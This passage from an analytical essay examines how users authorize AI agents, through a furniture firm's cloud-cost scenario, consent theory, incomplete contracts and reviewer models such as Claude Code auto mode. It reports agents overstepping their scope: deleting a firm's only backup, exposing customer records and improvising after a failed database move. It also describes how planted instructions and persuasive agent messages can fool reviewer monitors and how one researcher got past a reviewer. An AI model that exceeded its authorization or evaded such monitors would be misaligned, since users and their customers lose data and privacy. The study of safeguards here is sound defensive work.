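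The main reply to the objection is that the standard requires substantial rather than full understanding. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements*, argue that requiring complete understanding would make consent impossible, while requiring only a signature would make it too easy. People need to understand the "material" risks, those that a reasonable person must know about to choose among the alternatives. Beauchamp and Faden prefer institutional rules that produce more real authorizations, let through fewer uninformed ones and block fewer people who do understand, but they don't demand that the rules guarantee understanding every time. Requiring a quiz before every agent action might prevent many uninformed approvals but also block too many users who do understand.

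Open-ended plans are a harder case. Faden and Beauchamp accept that people can give others broad authority, and that a patient could autonomously leave all treatment decisions to a doctor. A user could therefore authorize an agent to choose its own steps. Under the test of material risks, the furniture firm's owner would need to know enough to compare this arrangement with the alternatives, such as having the agent list possible savings and paying an engineer to check the list. The owner would need to know that the agent will improvise if the plan fails, and that some of its choices could permanently destroy the firm's data.

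A general warning would not be enough. "The agent may delete important data" is true of almost any plan to reduce storage costs, so it does not help the owner judge this one. A useful explanation would identify what the agent could delete and what the firm would lose. The agent can often provide this for steps it has already chosen. For undecided steps, it can only describe the range of possibilities. The word "substantial" does not specify how much of that range the user must understand, so that is a matter of judgment.

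The view also faces a difficulty when a user ignores a good explanation. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes a patient who could have understood a simple explanation but did not try. Some philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough. Those who require actual understanding can answer that a doctor who notices the misunderstanding should explain again, and that an agent could do the same. But if they accept that the opportunity is enough, they concede that approval without understanding can sometimes create authority.

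### What it means for the cloud bill

On this view, the owner did not authorize the loss of the backup. The owner knew that the agent would delete a server but not that this would destroy the firm's only backup, which any reasonable owner would have needed to know. It makes no difference whether the agent had inspected the disk. It also would not have been enough for the agent to mention an "unreplicated volume" if the owner could not tell what that meant.

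The owner's approvals did not authorize the exposure of the customer records either. Even if the owner understood each change to the storage folder separately, they did not know they were deciding whether to put those records on the open internet. A broad authorization might have covered the switch to the old database, but nothing in the short plan indicated that the agent would improvise with the firm's orders.

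By contrast, approval can cover the lost discount, because someone who runs a business knows that suppliers sometimes change their prices and can understand that risk well enough to accept it without predicting the result. Requiring understanding therefore does not rule out every approval with unforeseeable consequences. It is often a stronger objection to approvals given when the effects were hidden from the user but someone could have explained them.

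A drawback of this view is that people with little technical knowledge can authorize less, although they may have the most to gain from an agent's help. An engineer could glance at the disk and approve deleting the server. The owner would need a much better explanation or an engineer's advice, and paying for the advice might use up the saving.

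## The view that users should authorize limits, not plans

The owner of the furniture firm may not know what a database snapshot is, but can say without an engineer's help that the firm could tolerate a night with its shop offline but not the loss of its order history, and that strangers must never read its customers' addresses. According to the third view, the user should turn this kind of knowledge into limits and leave the steps to the agent.

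To set a limit, users need to know how much loss they can accept, which they know better than anyone else. Judging a plan is harder because they have to predict what each step will lead to in a system they do not understand. For example, someone who gives an assistant a prepaid card with $200 on it knows that the card cannot cost them more than $200, even if they cannot foresee any of the purchases. The limit also covers steps the assistant has not yet thought of, which a plan cannot include.

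Authorizing limits also partly meets Faden and Beauchamp's demand that people understand the material risks. The owner cannot list the ways a database move might fail, but the right limits let them understand the worst damage any failure could do.

This view depends on limits that hold, and Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw did not hold. A bank or a supplier's access controls can enforce a limit even if the model's context no longer includes the user's instruction.

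### Kinds of limit

The most basic limit is on access. The agent gets its own account, whose credentials open only certain servers and folders. If it tries to open another folder, the supplier's software blocks it, whatever reason the agent gives. Security engineers use "least privilege" to mean giving a program only the access its task needs, and "failing closed" to mean blocking anything the rules do not clearly allow. MiniScope, one of the research systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, uses an optimization program to find the smallest sufficient set of privileges. But access limits only control which resources the agent can use, and it can still do harm with those. For example, permission to delete one idle server can also let the agent delete the disk that holds the only backup.

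A spending cap applies to the total across all steps, so a hundred small purchases can use it up just as one large purchase can. It works best when whoever processes the payments enforces it. Some cloud budget tools only send a warning when spending passes a threshold, and charges can take hours to show up, so an agent can keep spending past the limit.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets the user sign a limit. A user who wants concert tickets as soon as they go on sale can sign an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a time limit. The agent can then buy without the user present once an offer meets the conditions. Because the signature is cryptographic, the seller and the payment company can check that the user agreed to those terms without relying on the agent. But the mandate can only prove that a purchase met the signed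 conditions, so the agent could buy tickets under the maximum price for seats the user would not have wanted, such as ones behind a pillar.

Expiry dates end a permission after a set time or when the task is finished, so a forgotten permission does not stay open for years. Permissions in existing products do not always expire this way. Michael and Roesner found that a new session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, starts without the permissions of earlier sessions, but an old session keeps its access to the user's folders and can use that access again if the user reopens the session. They found no way to revoke the access permanently except through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

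An isolated workspace lets the agent make mistakes without damaging the original files or systems. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and can reach only the apps the user connects. For persistent agents inside the company, OpenAI combines a sandbox with a separate identity for the agent, which should make it easier to see what the agent did and to revoke its access without locking out a person. Isolation helps less when the task is to change the outside world, as when the agent has to change the furniture firm's real servers to lower its bill.

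Undo limits the loss after the agent has acted. A supplier can keep deleted disks for 30 days, a folder can keep old versions of its files, and a mail program can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. For this to work, the agent must not be able to permanently delete the saved copies, and someone must notice the mistake in time. A missing backup is easy to overlook because a firm may not check for one until it needs it. Undo can also cause damage. If the owner restores yesterday's database to reverse a mistake, the orders received since that copy was made are lost.

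### From reading to drafting to acting

Staged permission puts several of these limits in sequence. At first the agent can only read, and it might list the firm's servers with the cost and last use of each. Next it can draft the commands that would switch off five servers, but its account lacks permission to run those commands. It can act only in the last stage, perhaps on one unimportant server before the rest. Each stage uses different credentials, so an agent that tries to act too early is blocked, and nobody has to rely on it to hold back.

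The main advantage is that the user learns something about the agent before it can do much harm. A draft is also easier to check than a plan because it contains the exact commands. The owner could pay an engineer to review one list of drafts for half an hour, which is cheaper than keeping the engineer on call to answer prompts for a month.

Good work at one stage is evidence about the next only if the two stages are alike. Yue's small test inbox was in effect a first stage, and it did not reveal the fault that her real inbox triggered. An owner who had seen three weeks of sensible drafts about idle servers would still know little about how the agent handles a failed database move at night. Someone also has to decide when to widen the permission. If a product widens it automatically after twenty accepted drafts, a user who accepts drafts without reading them will give the agent more permission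 without having learned anything about it.

### Who decides when the contract runs out

Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts between people. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete because people cannot think of every situation, cannot always describe those they think of, and would find it too expensive to write them all down. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, therefore ask who decides when something happens that the contract does not cover.

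Grossman and Hart separate specific rights, which the contract lists, from residual rights, which are all the others. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book. The book then sells well enough to justify another print run, which the contract does not mention, so the decision belongs to whoever owns the press. They define ownership as holding these residual rights.

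A user who approves a confirmation prompt grants the agent one specific right at a time. A user who says "Do whatever you think best" also grants the residual rights, which cover any decision the user hasn't specified. A user who sets limits divides the residual rights, letting the agent decide whatever comes up within those limits and keeping all other decisions.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce ownership to the power to keep other people away from an asset. Their example of a yacht shows how this power influences what people do long before anyone uses it. A chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to a tycoon who charters the boat. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal split would give the chef 80, so the chef does not learn the cuisine. If the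 tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef splits the 240 with the tycoon alone and gets 120, which is enough to make learning worthwhile.

Only part of this theory applies to AI agents. The chef learns the cuisine in the hope of sharing the gains, but there is little reason to think a software agent would work harder to keep its access to a storage folder. Excluding an agent from a resource only restricts what it can do. The theory therefore supports letting the user control access, but it does not predict how well the agent will behave with the access it has. Grossman and Hart also stress that giving control to one party has a drawback, because the other party loses it. Each limit that stops a harmful step will also stop some useful ones.

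### Foreseeing losses instead of events

The claim that people can agree on losses without foreseeing their causes resembles a theorem in Maskin and Tirole's *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). The theorem concerns two parties who cannot describe the events that may occur but can assign probabilities to how well or badly each of them will end up. Under certain conditions, they can do as well as if they could describe the events. They write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know what has happened.

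Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, gives an example. A seller spends an amount *e*₁ on research, which raises the value *v* of a future product to the buyer. The buyer spends *e*₂ on developing a component that lowers the seller's production cost *c*. Neither can say in advance what the product will look like. They agree that, once it exists, the buyer will report *v*, the seller will report *c*, and the price will be *v* + *c* + *k*, where *k* is a constant that they choose so that both come out ahead. The seller's profit is the price minus the two costs:

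(*v* + *c* + *k*) − *c* − *e*₁ = *v* + *k* − *e*₁

The seller therefore receives all of any increase in *v*, and does exactly as much research as is worth doing. The buyer likewise bears all of *c*, and so has a full incentive to reduce it. To deter false reports, each side may challenge the other's. The challenged party pays a fine and then chooses between two deals, which the challenger has designed so that only someone who lied would prefer the second. A challenger who is wrong pays a fine twice as large.

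The conditions are demanding. The two parties must agree on the probabilities, and both must find out afterwards what happened. The ideal contract must not need to distinguish between situations in which the parties' preferences are the same. The parties must also either be able to bind themselves not to renegotiate or dislike risk. Maskin concedes that it may be "too much to expect" that real people can forecast their payoffs.

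The furniture firm fails at least two of these conditions. The owner cannot put a probability on losing the order history, and may never learn that a stranger copied the customer records. But setting limits requires less than the theorem does. The owner needs only a worst outcome they could bear and some mechanism that rules out anything worse, not odds for every outcome. Maskin and Tirole's result makes it defensible to agree on payoffs without agreeing on events, but it does not show that any particular set of caps will keep losses within bounds.

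Economists argued most about renegotiation. Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give the idea of incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. As Maskin describes the model, parties who cannot rule out renegotiation do no better with clever mechanisms than with no contract at all. Maskin answers that this holds only if the parties are indifferent to risk.

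Spending caps have the same problem. Suppose the furniture firm's agent reaches its cap halfway through the database move and asks for another $150 to finish. The shop is offline, and refusing would cost more than $150, so the owner agrees. A cap that the user can raise with one click under pressure protects them about as well as a confirmation prompt. The owner could have set a one-day delay on any increase, but then the shop might stay offline for a day.

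### What limits leave unsaid

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this branch of economics to AI. It compares a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's actions during training. It argues that designers cannot write a complete reward function for much the same reasons that lawyers cannot write a complete contract, so gaps in a reward function are normal rather than mistakes.

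Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, taken from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract didn't cover vases either would walk around it, knowing that a court, an employer or their own conscience would hold them to an unwritten term against breaking things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that AI systems will need some way to consult such outside norms. A fixed rule to disturb as little as possible would not work, because the boxes might contain equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase.

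Limits restrict how bad the result can be, but what the agent may do within them also depends on the purpose of the task and on unwritten terms. For example, a $100 cap on new charges does not authorize the agent to waste $100, and access to a folder does not authorize it to scramble the files inside.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on research about workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect to teach creative problem-solving. "Cut the cloud bill" is a similarly measurable goal, but the bill does not show whether the backups are safe. The owner most needs limits on what the goal leaves out.

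OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, required a model working on its own to stay within a scope agreed with the user. The scope settles which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

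OpenAI replaced the 2025 edition of its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the aim as good judgment in situations that instructions do not address, and faithfulness to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users direct the work within boundaries set by OpenAI and developers, and that models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

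The word "foreseeable" helps the furniture firm's owner, since an agent can foresee things that the owner cannot, such as what will happen to a disk when its server is removed. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, but training doesn't guarantee that they will, so the Spec can improve what an agent does within the user's limits but cannot replace those limits.

### From the user's words to an enforced rule

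If the owner types "never make customer data public", that sentence limits the agent only if software turns it into a rule and applies the rule to each action. Michael and Roesner sorted 21 proposed permission systems by how they handle these steps.

The systems differ first in how users express what they want. Some accept ordinary sentences. Others offer a menu such as "always", "once" or "never", or let the user label data as private or public, fill in structured rules, or write code. The system then derives an internal rule. It may use the user's choice unchanged, translate it by a fixed procedure, have an AI model interpret the user's words, or have the model guess the rule from the task without asking for one. Five of the 21 systems never ask the user for a rule. To enforce the rule, systems use ordinary code, have an AI model judge each action, or ask the user. One system relies only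 on the agent to comply.

Most of the proposals pursue one or two of three aims. Twelve try to spare the user effort, eleven express the rules in an unambiguous formal language, and twelve enforce them deterministically, so that the same rule always gives the same answer. None fully achieves all three. Of the twelve that try to save effort, five also have deterministic enforcement and two have formal rules. As with incomplete contracts, the sentences that people find easy to write are hard for software to interpret precisely. Michael and Roesner think researchers could build a system that meets all three aims.

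The count of twelve for deterministic enforcement is somewhat generous because it includes systems that ask the user to decide, and a user may answer the same question differently when tired. None of the 21 comes with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

The five commercial agents do better on the last point, since most let users revise permissions over time, but worse on the others. Michael and Roesner found that the agents tend to make users choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they have little control over. Codex lets users turn its reviewer on and off, but the setting covers every tool in the session. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail freely, although the ordinary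 chat mode needed permission to do so.

These findings date from mid-2026 and concern closed products that change quickly. In September, OpenAI gave users of dots "Custom Rules" for what their agents may do, with a separate check before each agent acts. For now, though, users who want a firm limit will often find it in a bank's or cloud provider's controls rather than in the agent's own settings.

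### Limits for the cloud bill

The furniture firm's owner could have replaced the short plan with a list like this:

- The agent may read billing and usage records. It may change only the servers and folders that the owner has named.
- It may delete servers, but the supplier keeps every deleted disk for 30 days, and the agent's account cannot shorten that time.
- Nothing in the firm's main storage account can be open to the public.
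- When the agent moves a database, the old machine stays intact for a week. If the move fails, the agent goes back to the old machine, or takes the shop offline and calls the owner.
- New charges may come to $100 in total, and the agent may not sign up for anything longer than a month.
- All these permissions end on the last day of the month.

Under these limits the agent would still have deleted the idle server, because neither it nor the owner knew about the backup. But the disk would have remained for 30 days. The firm could have recovered its backup only if someone noticed the loss within that time, so the owner would be wise to add a monthly test of the backups.

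The ban on public storage would have kept the customer records private. It applies to the state of the account rather than to any particular step, so the supplier would have refused to make the folder public no matter what the agent had moved into it or when. The owner did not need to foresee the combination. The ban also protects the customers, who never had a chance to consent. The drawback is that the product photos need a separate account or the paid delivery service.

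The staff would have lost some sleep over the failed database move, and the firm might have lost a night's sales, but the day's orders would still have been on the old machine.

Limits restrain the agent, not the supplier's account manager, and none on the list would have preserved the discount. The $100 limit covers new charges, but the supplier raised the price of services the firm already had. The owner could have forbidden the agent to cut spending by more than 10%, but that would have defeated the purpose of the exercise.

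The list costs the firm money even when nothing goes wrong, because the firm pays for disks it has deleted and for two database machines for a week. Writing the list also takes some expertise. The owner can say that customer records must stay private, but someone has to know that the supplier can block public access across a whole account, and find the setting. An engineer at the supplier or the agent's developer could write a good default list once for thousands of small firms, which seems more realistic than expecting each owner to write one. Experiments can test how well people choose such rules for themselves.

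### Permitted steps that add up, and secrets that get out

One objection is that an agent can stay within every limit and still cause an outcome the user ruled out. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice attack, every step was permitted, but together the steps would have given the auditor the raw rows. Access limits can't prevent this because they apply to each step separately.

Some limits cover the combined effect of several steps. A spending cap applies to the running total, and the ban on public storage applies to the result. To control where information goes, several of the systems in Michael and Roesner's survey use security labels. The software marks the invoices as private, and any file the agent makes from them carries the same mark. A tool that sends data outside the firm cannot accept a marked file, so the raw rows cannot leave, whatever steps the agent takes.

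Labels are probably the best answer to the objection, but people still have to make some judgments about content. The totals that the auditor needs also come from private invoices, so the same rule would block them unless someone decides that totals may go out and rows may not. Michael and Roesner add that users of such systems can often label their own request but not the outside data or the tools.

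Another objection is that undo restores only what the user still controls, which excludes information that has been disclosed. The owner can close a public folder within a minute of finding it open, but cannot make a stranger forget the addresses or give back the copies. The same is true of an email that someone has read. Limits on disclosure therefore have to prevent the act, or at least delay it long enough for someone to review it. That is a good reason to give an agent permission to delete, with a 30-day bin for recovery, before permission to send.

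Reading may not always be a safe first stage. Many agents send what they read to the developer's servers for the model to process, so the developer receives a private document before the agent drafts or sends anything for the user. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner examined, only one tries to protect the user's data from the agent's own provider. In the cloud bill example, the owner could avoid most of this exposure by letting the agent see each file's size and date of last use, which is all it needs to find savings, but not the customers' names and addresses inside.

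## The view that a second model should review actions for the user

Limits leave some decisions open, such as whether the auditor may have the invoice totals or whether a purchase within the spending cap serves the task. According to the fourth view, a second AI model should make these decisions while the agent works.

A reviewer model does not tire by the fiftieth request or feel pressure to approve an action because the shop is offline. It can have technical knowledge, such as what a database snapshot is, and it costs far less than an engineer on call. When Anthropic compared its own reviewer with 1,053 paid testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands and the testers blocked 13.6%.

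A reviewer can also check whether the user's words cover an action before the agent takes it, instead of leaving the user to dispute the agent's interpretation afterwards. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, a post about OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue for separating the reviewer from the main agent. Training the main agent to finish tasks pressures it to treat a request for approval as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

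### One action's path through auto mode

Suppose the furniture firm's agent is Claude Code in auto mode, and it tries to delete the idle server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the checks that follow.

Auto mode first applies fixed rules to decide which actions need review. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without review, and so does any specific action the user has allowed in advance. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any command, because they would let the most damaging commands skip review. The agent can also edit files without review inside the project folder, where version control lets the user inspect and reverse the changes.

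Deleting a server fits neither exception, so the command goes to the reviewer. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a one-word answer. If it finds no problem, the command runs. If it flags the command, the model examines the same material again, reasoning through the block rules, the exceptions and what the user asked for. The main purpose of this slower check is to allow harmless actions that the filter flagged.

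Under the instructions for interpreting the user's words, whatever the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorize a mass deletion. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the user's message must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. An approval normally covers one action, and some blocks stay in place whatever the user says.

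A blocked agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The default rules now block the agent from deleting stored resources that it did not create and the user did not name. The request "Cut the cloud bill" does not name a server, so the reviewer should stop the agent. If the agent then asked about that server, the owner would probably say yes, and the deletion could go ahead. The reviewer would have confirmed that the owner wanted the server deleted, but the owner still would not know about the backup.

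### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes tool outputs, since a web page or file may contain instructions that an attacker has planted. A separate scan looks for such instructions before the agent reads the outputs.

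Anthropic tested the reviewer with other inputs. When it also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on real cases of overreach. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

A drawback of this design is that if the agent had found the firm's only backup on the server's disk and not mentioned it, the reviewer would not have seen the search result. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts separately. For instance, before running a command that could discard unsaved programming work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer.

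OpenAI made a different choice. According to *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks of its own, but rarely does. A reviewer like this could have found the backup, but it would also have read text that the agent or an attacker may have written to persuade it.

A command's text may not show what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because each project defines "clean" for itself. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command would destroy a file, and ran auto mode on them with an OpenAI model as the reviewer. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks. It fell to 6.9% when the software first ran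 each command in an isolated copy and showed the reviewer the effects. These figures don't measure Anthropic's product, which uses a different reviewer model, but they show how much a reviewer can miss if it reads only the command. A trial run can't reveal everything either. The furniture firm's agent, for example, could not use an isolated copy of its own files to test deleting a rented server.

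The reviewer can also lose restrictions that the user types. If the user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent should not upload its changes, the reviewer treats this as a reason to block uploads until the user lifts the restriction. Such a block might have saved Summer Yue's emails. But the reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that compaction can remove it, as happened to Yue's. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to set a rule that forbids the action.

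### Recognizing danger but misjudging consent

In March, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real overreaching actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

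The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding the slower check removed most of the false alarms, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one example, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes). The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, and the reviewer treated the user's words as permission. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic writes that the reviewer finds "approval-shaped evidence" and does not check whether it covers everything the action could affect. Changes to the reviewer's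 instructions did more harm than good.

This is difficult because, as O'Neill points out, people consent to an act under a description. Someone can want a set of changes cleaned up without wanting to overwrite their colleagues' history, even if that is one way to do it. A better detector of dangerous commands would not solve the problem, because the reviewer had already detected the danger.

Models do much better when the permission is explicit. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reviewers on the same operations with and without valid written permission. A refund, for example, might be allowed while an employee's delegation was active and forbidden after it was withdrawn. Two of the reviewers made no errors in 160 cases. On another set of 1,215 requests, adding a second reviewer prevented a strong reviewer's one wrong approval but rejected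 171 requests that the rules allowed.

Vague requests are much harder to review. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the targets, the risk or the possible extent of the damage was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization, partly because it does not review edits inside the project. But the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it did examine. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts the 17%, because their tasks were a different workload from Anthropic's employee sessions.

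People also find it hard to judge whether a user authorized an action. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether each of 106 actions by office agents was authorized, and they answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings. In some cases the user's words may not provide an answer. A reviewing model that must answer yes or no will then be deciding something the user left open, however carefully it reads the instructions.

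The March figures may also be out of date. Anthropic has moved the default reviewer to a newer model and tightened it after tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. In those tests, the reviewer's miss rate on invented attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### Flagged sessions and the new default

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's reviewer with users who approve actions themselves. It covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live company database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of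 auto mode sessions. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison is encouraging, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, so manual sessions may have involved more work that could do serious damage. The safety system may also have flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, which would lower the share with serious harm even if the reviewer had prevented nothing. The figures therefore do not show the rate of harm in all sessions or how much of the gap the reviewer caused.

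Auto mode began in March as an optional preview. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, the company announced that most Claude apps on those plans would get the same default the next week. It also turned auto mode on by default in Claude Science that month (Anthropic, 2026). Auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations with special settings for health data.

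OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April, handles requests to go beyond the Codex sandbox. Actions the sandbox already permits run without review. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280, and the reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those seven and asked the user about the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. In tests with invented cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security or defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

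### From "would have approved" to "authorized"

Supporters of a reviewer can argue that a confirmation prompt is meant to find out whether the user agrees. If a model can predict the user's answer accurately, the prompt adds only delay, so an action the user would have approved should have the same authority as one they did approve. OpenAI's tests partly reflect this reasoning, since they measured how often the reviewer accepted requests that users had approved.

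The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of argument in *The Original Position* (1973). He was criticizing John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Suppose Dworkin had not known on Monday what his painting was worth and would have sold it for $100, but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. It would be unfair to force him to sell at that price on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to it on Monday. Dworkin concluded that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

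The waiver account of consent helps explain why. If a man takes a friend's camera while she is out, correctly predicting that she would have said yes, she may not mind, but she has not lent it to him. The prediction may excuse him, but it does not give him the authority to decide for her. She was also entitled to refuse for no good reason, and he took away her chance to do so.

It is also unclear which hypothetical answer should count. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so a reviewer that predicted what a hurried user would click would approve almost every action. The furniture firm's owner would have agreed to delete the server if asked in the agent's words, but would have refused if told about the backup. The reviewer could instead predict what a fully informed and attentive owner would say. That prediction is a better guide to the owner's interests, but it is not a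 decision the owner actually made.

Doctors sometimes act on hypothetical consent, as when they operate on an unconscious patient who would want to live. They do so because they cannot ask the patient and waiting would be dangerous. That justification does not apply to an agent whose user is at the keyboard, because the agent can ask. The failed database move is closer to the medical case, since the owner was asleep and the shop was offline, but the agent could still have phoned the owner.

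A better defence of the reviewer relies on actual consent. A user who turns on auto mode has agreed to let a model decide which actions may run. Biobank donors likewise agree to let a committee decide which studies may use their samples, so defending a study doesn't require claiming that every donor would have approved it. On this view, the reviewer's authority comes from the user's choice to appoint it, and predicting the user's wishes is only part of how it does its job.

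This defence works best for people who made that choice. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Jeroen Vonk (2026) recalls moving all his work to auto mode before the change, knowing what it did and accepting the blame if it failed. After 14 August, he notes, the setting "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Claude Code shows new users a notice in their first auto mode session, and they can switch modes with one keypress. But keeping a default is weak evidence that a user has appointed a reviewer. On Sheehan's account of broad consent, the user would need to know at least who decides and under what rules.

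Even a user who deliberately chooses a reviewer may not have specified whether it should check for the user's consent or decide on the user's behalf. If it is only meant to check for consent, its mistaken approval doesn't authorize the action, just as a receptionist who misreads a note and lets a stranger into a flat doesn't make the stranger a guest. A reviewer appointed to decide may still authorize an action by approving it unwisely, as when a manager with power over expenses approves a foolish one.

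Anthropic's instructions mostly describe the reviewer as a checker. By that standard, the overreaching actions it let through in March remained unauthorized. But when the user has said nothing and no rule forbids an action, the reviewer also acts as a deputy, because its approval decides whether the action runs. In either role, it can have no more authority than the user can give, so neither the reviewer nor the furniture firm's owner could waive the customers' claims to privacy.

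### Who writes the rules

The owner also did not write the rules that the reviewer applies. Anthropic wrote more than twenty default block rules in March, and the list has since grown to several dozen. It also wrote a single set of instructions for interpreting every user's words. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Anthropic, as the supplier, has acquired many of the residual rights, because it sets the rules for situations that the user never mentioned.

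These rules can change after the user has agreed to rely on them. In March, the defaults blocked the agent from uploading changes straight to a project's main branch, because that skips review by colleagues. Anthropic's current documentation lists such uploads as allowed. A team that relied on the old default now has to add its own rule to get the same protection.

The supplier also chooses the balance between interruptions and missed dangers. A firm with fragile systems might prefer the fast filter alone, despite its 8.5% false-alarm rate, to adding a second check that lets more overreach through. Anthropic has a commercial interest in uninterrupted work, and it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This does not show that Anthropic chose badly, but its customers are the ones who would lose files if a dangerous action were missed.

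Users keep some control. They can print Anthropic's default rules, forbid additional actions and list the services they trust. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and lets individuals replace it, although an employer's policy takes precedence. Specialists probably write better rules than the furniture firm's owner would. But few owners will read several dozen entries about programming tools, so most people will end up with the supplier's defaults.

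Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, would rely less on the reviewer. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), he objects that AI-based defences are non-deterministic, so the same action may not always get the same answer. He prefers a sandbox that restricts access to files and network connections by fixed rules. When auto mode became the default, he accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

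In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks using planted instructions succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Willison wanted independent confirmation of this result too. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got past the reviewer with a different kind of attack. Willison and Rehberger both conclude that it is safer to limit what the agent can reach.

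For the furniture firm, a ban on public storage enforced by the cloud supplier would hold even if the reviewer made a mistake. The reviewer would still be useful for actions the ban does not cover. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer can follow that advice, but the same advice would return the decision about the server to an owner who does not know what is on the disk.

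## Do people examine what they approve?

A user who has not read a request does not know what act they are approving. Their approval is therefore inadequate even on the view that a user need only approve the act, not its consequences, and it falls further short of Faden and Beauchamp's standard of understanding. If most people approve without reading, the case for limits and reviewer models is stronger, because with both, fewer decisions depend on the user's attention.

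Researchers measured how carefully people read approval requests long before AI agents existed, in studies of consent boxes, phone apps, web browsers and hospital software. Their results help explain how people respond to agents' requests.

### Consent boxes, app permissions and browser warnings

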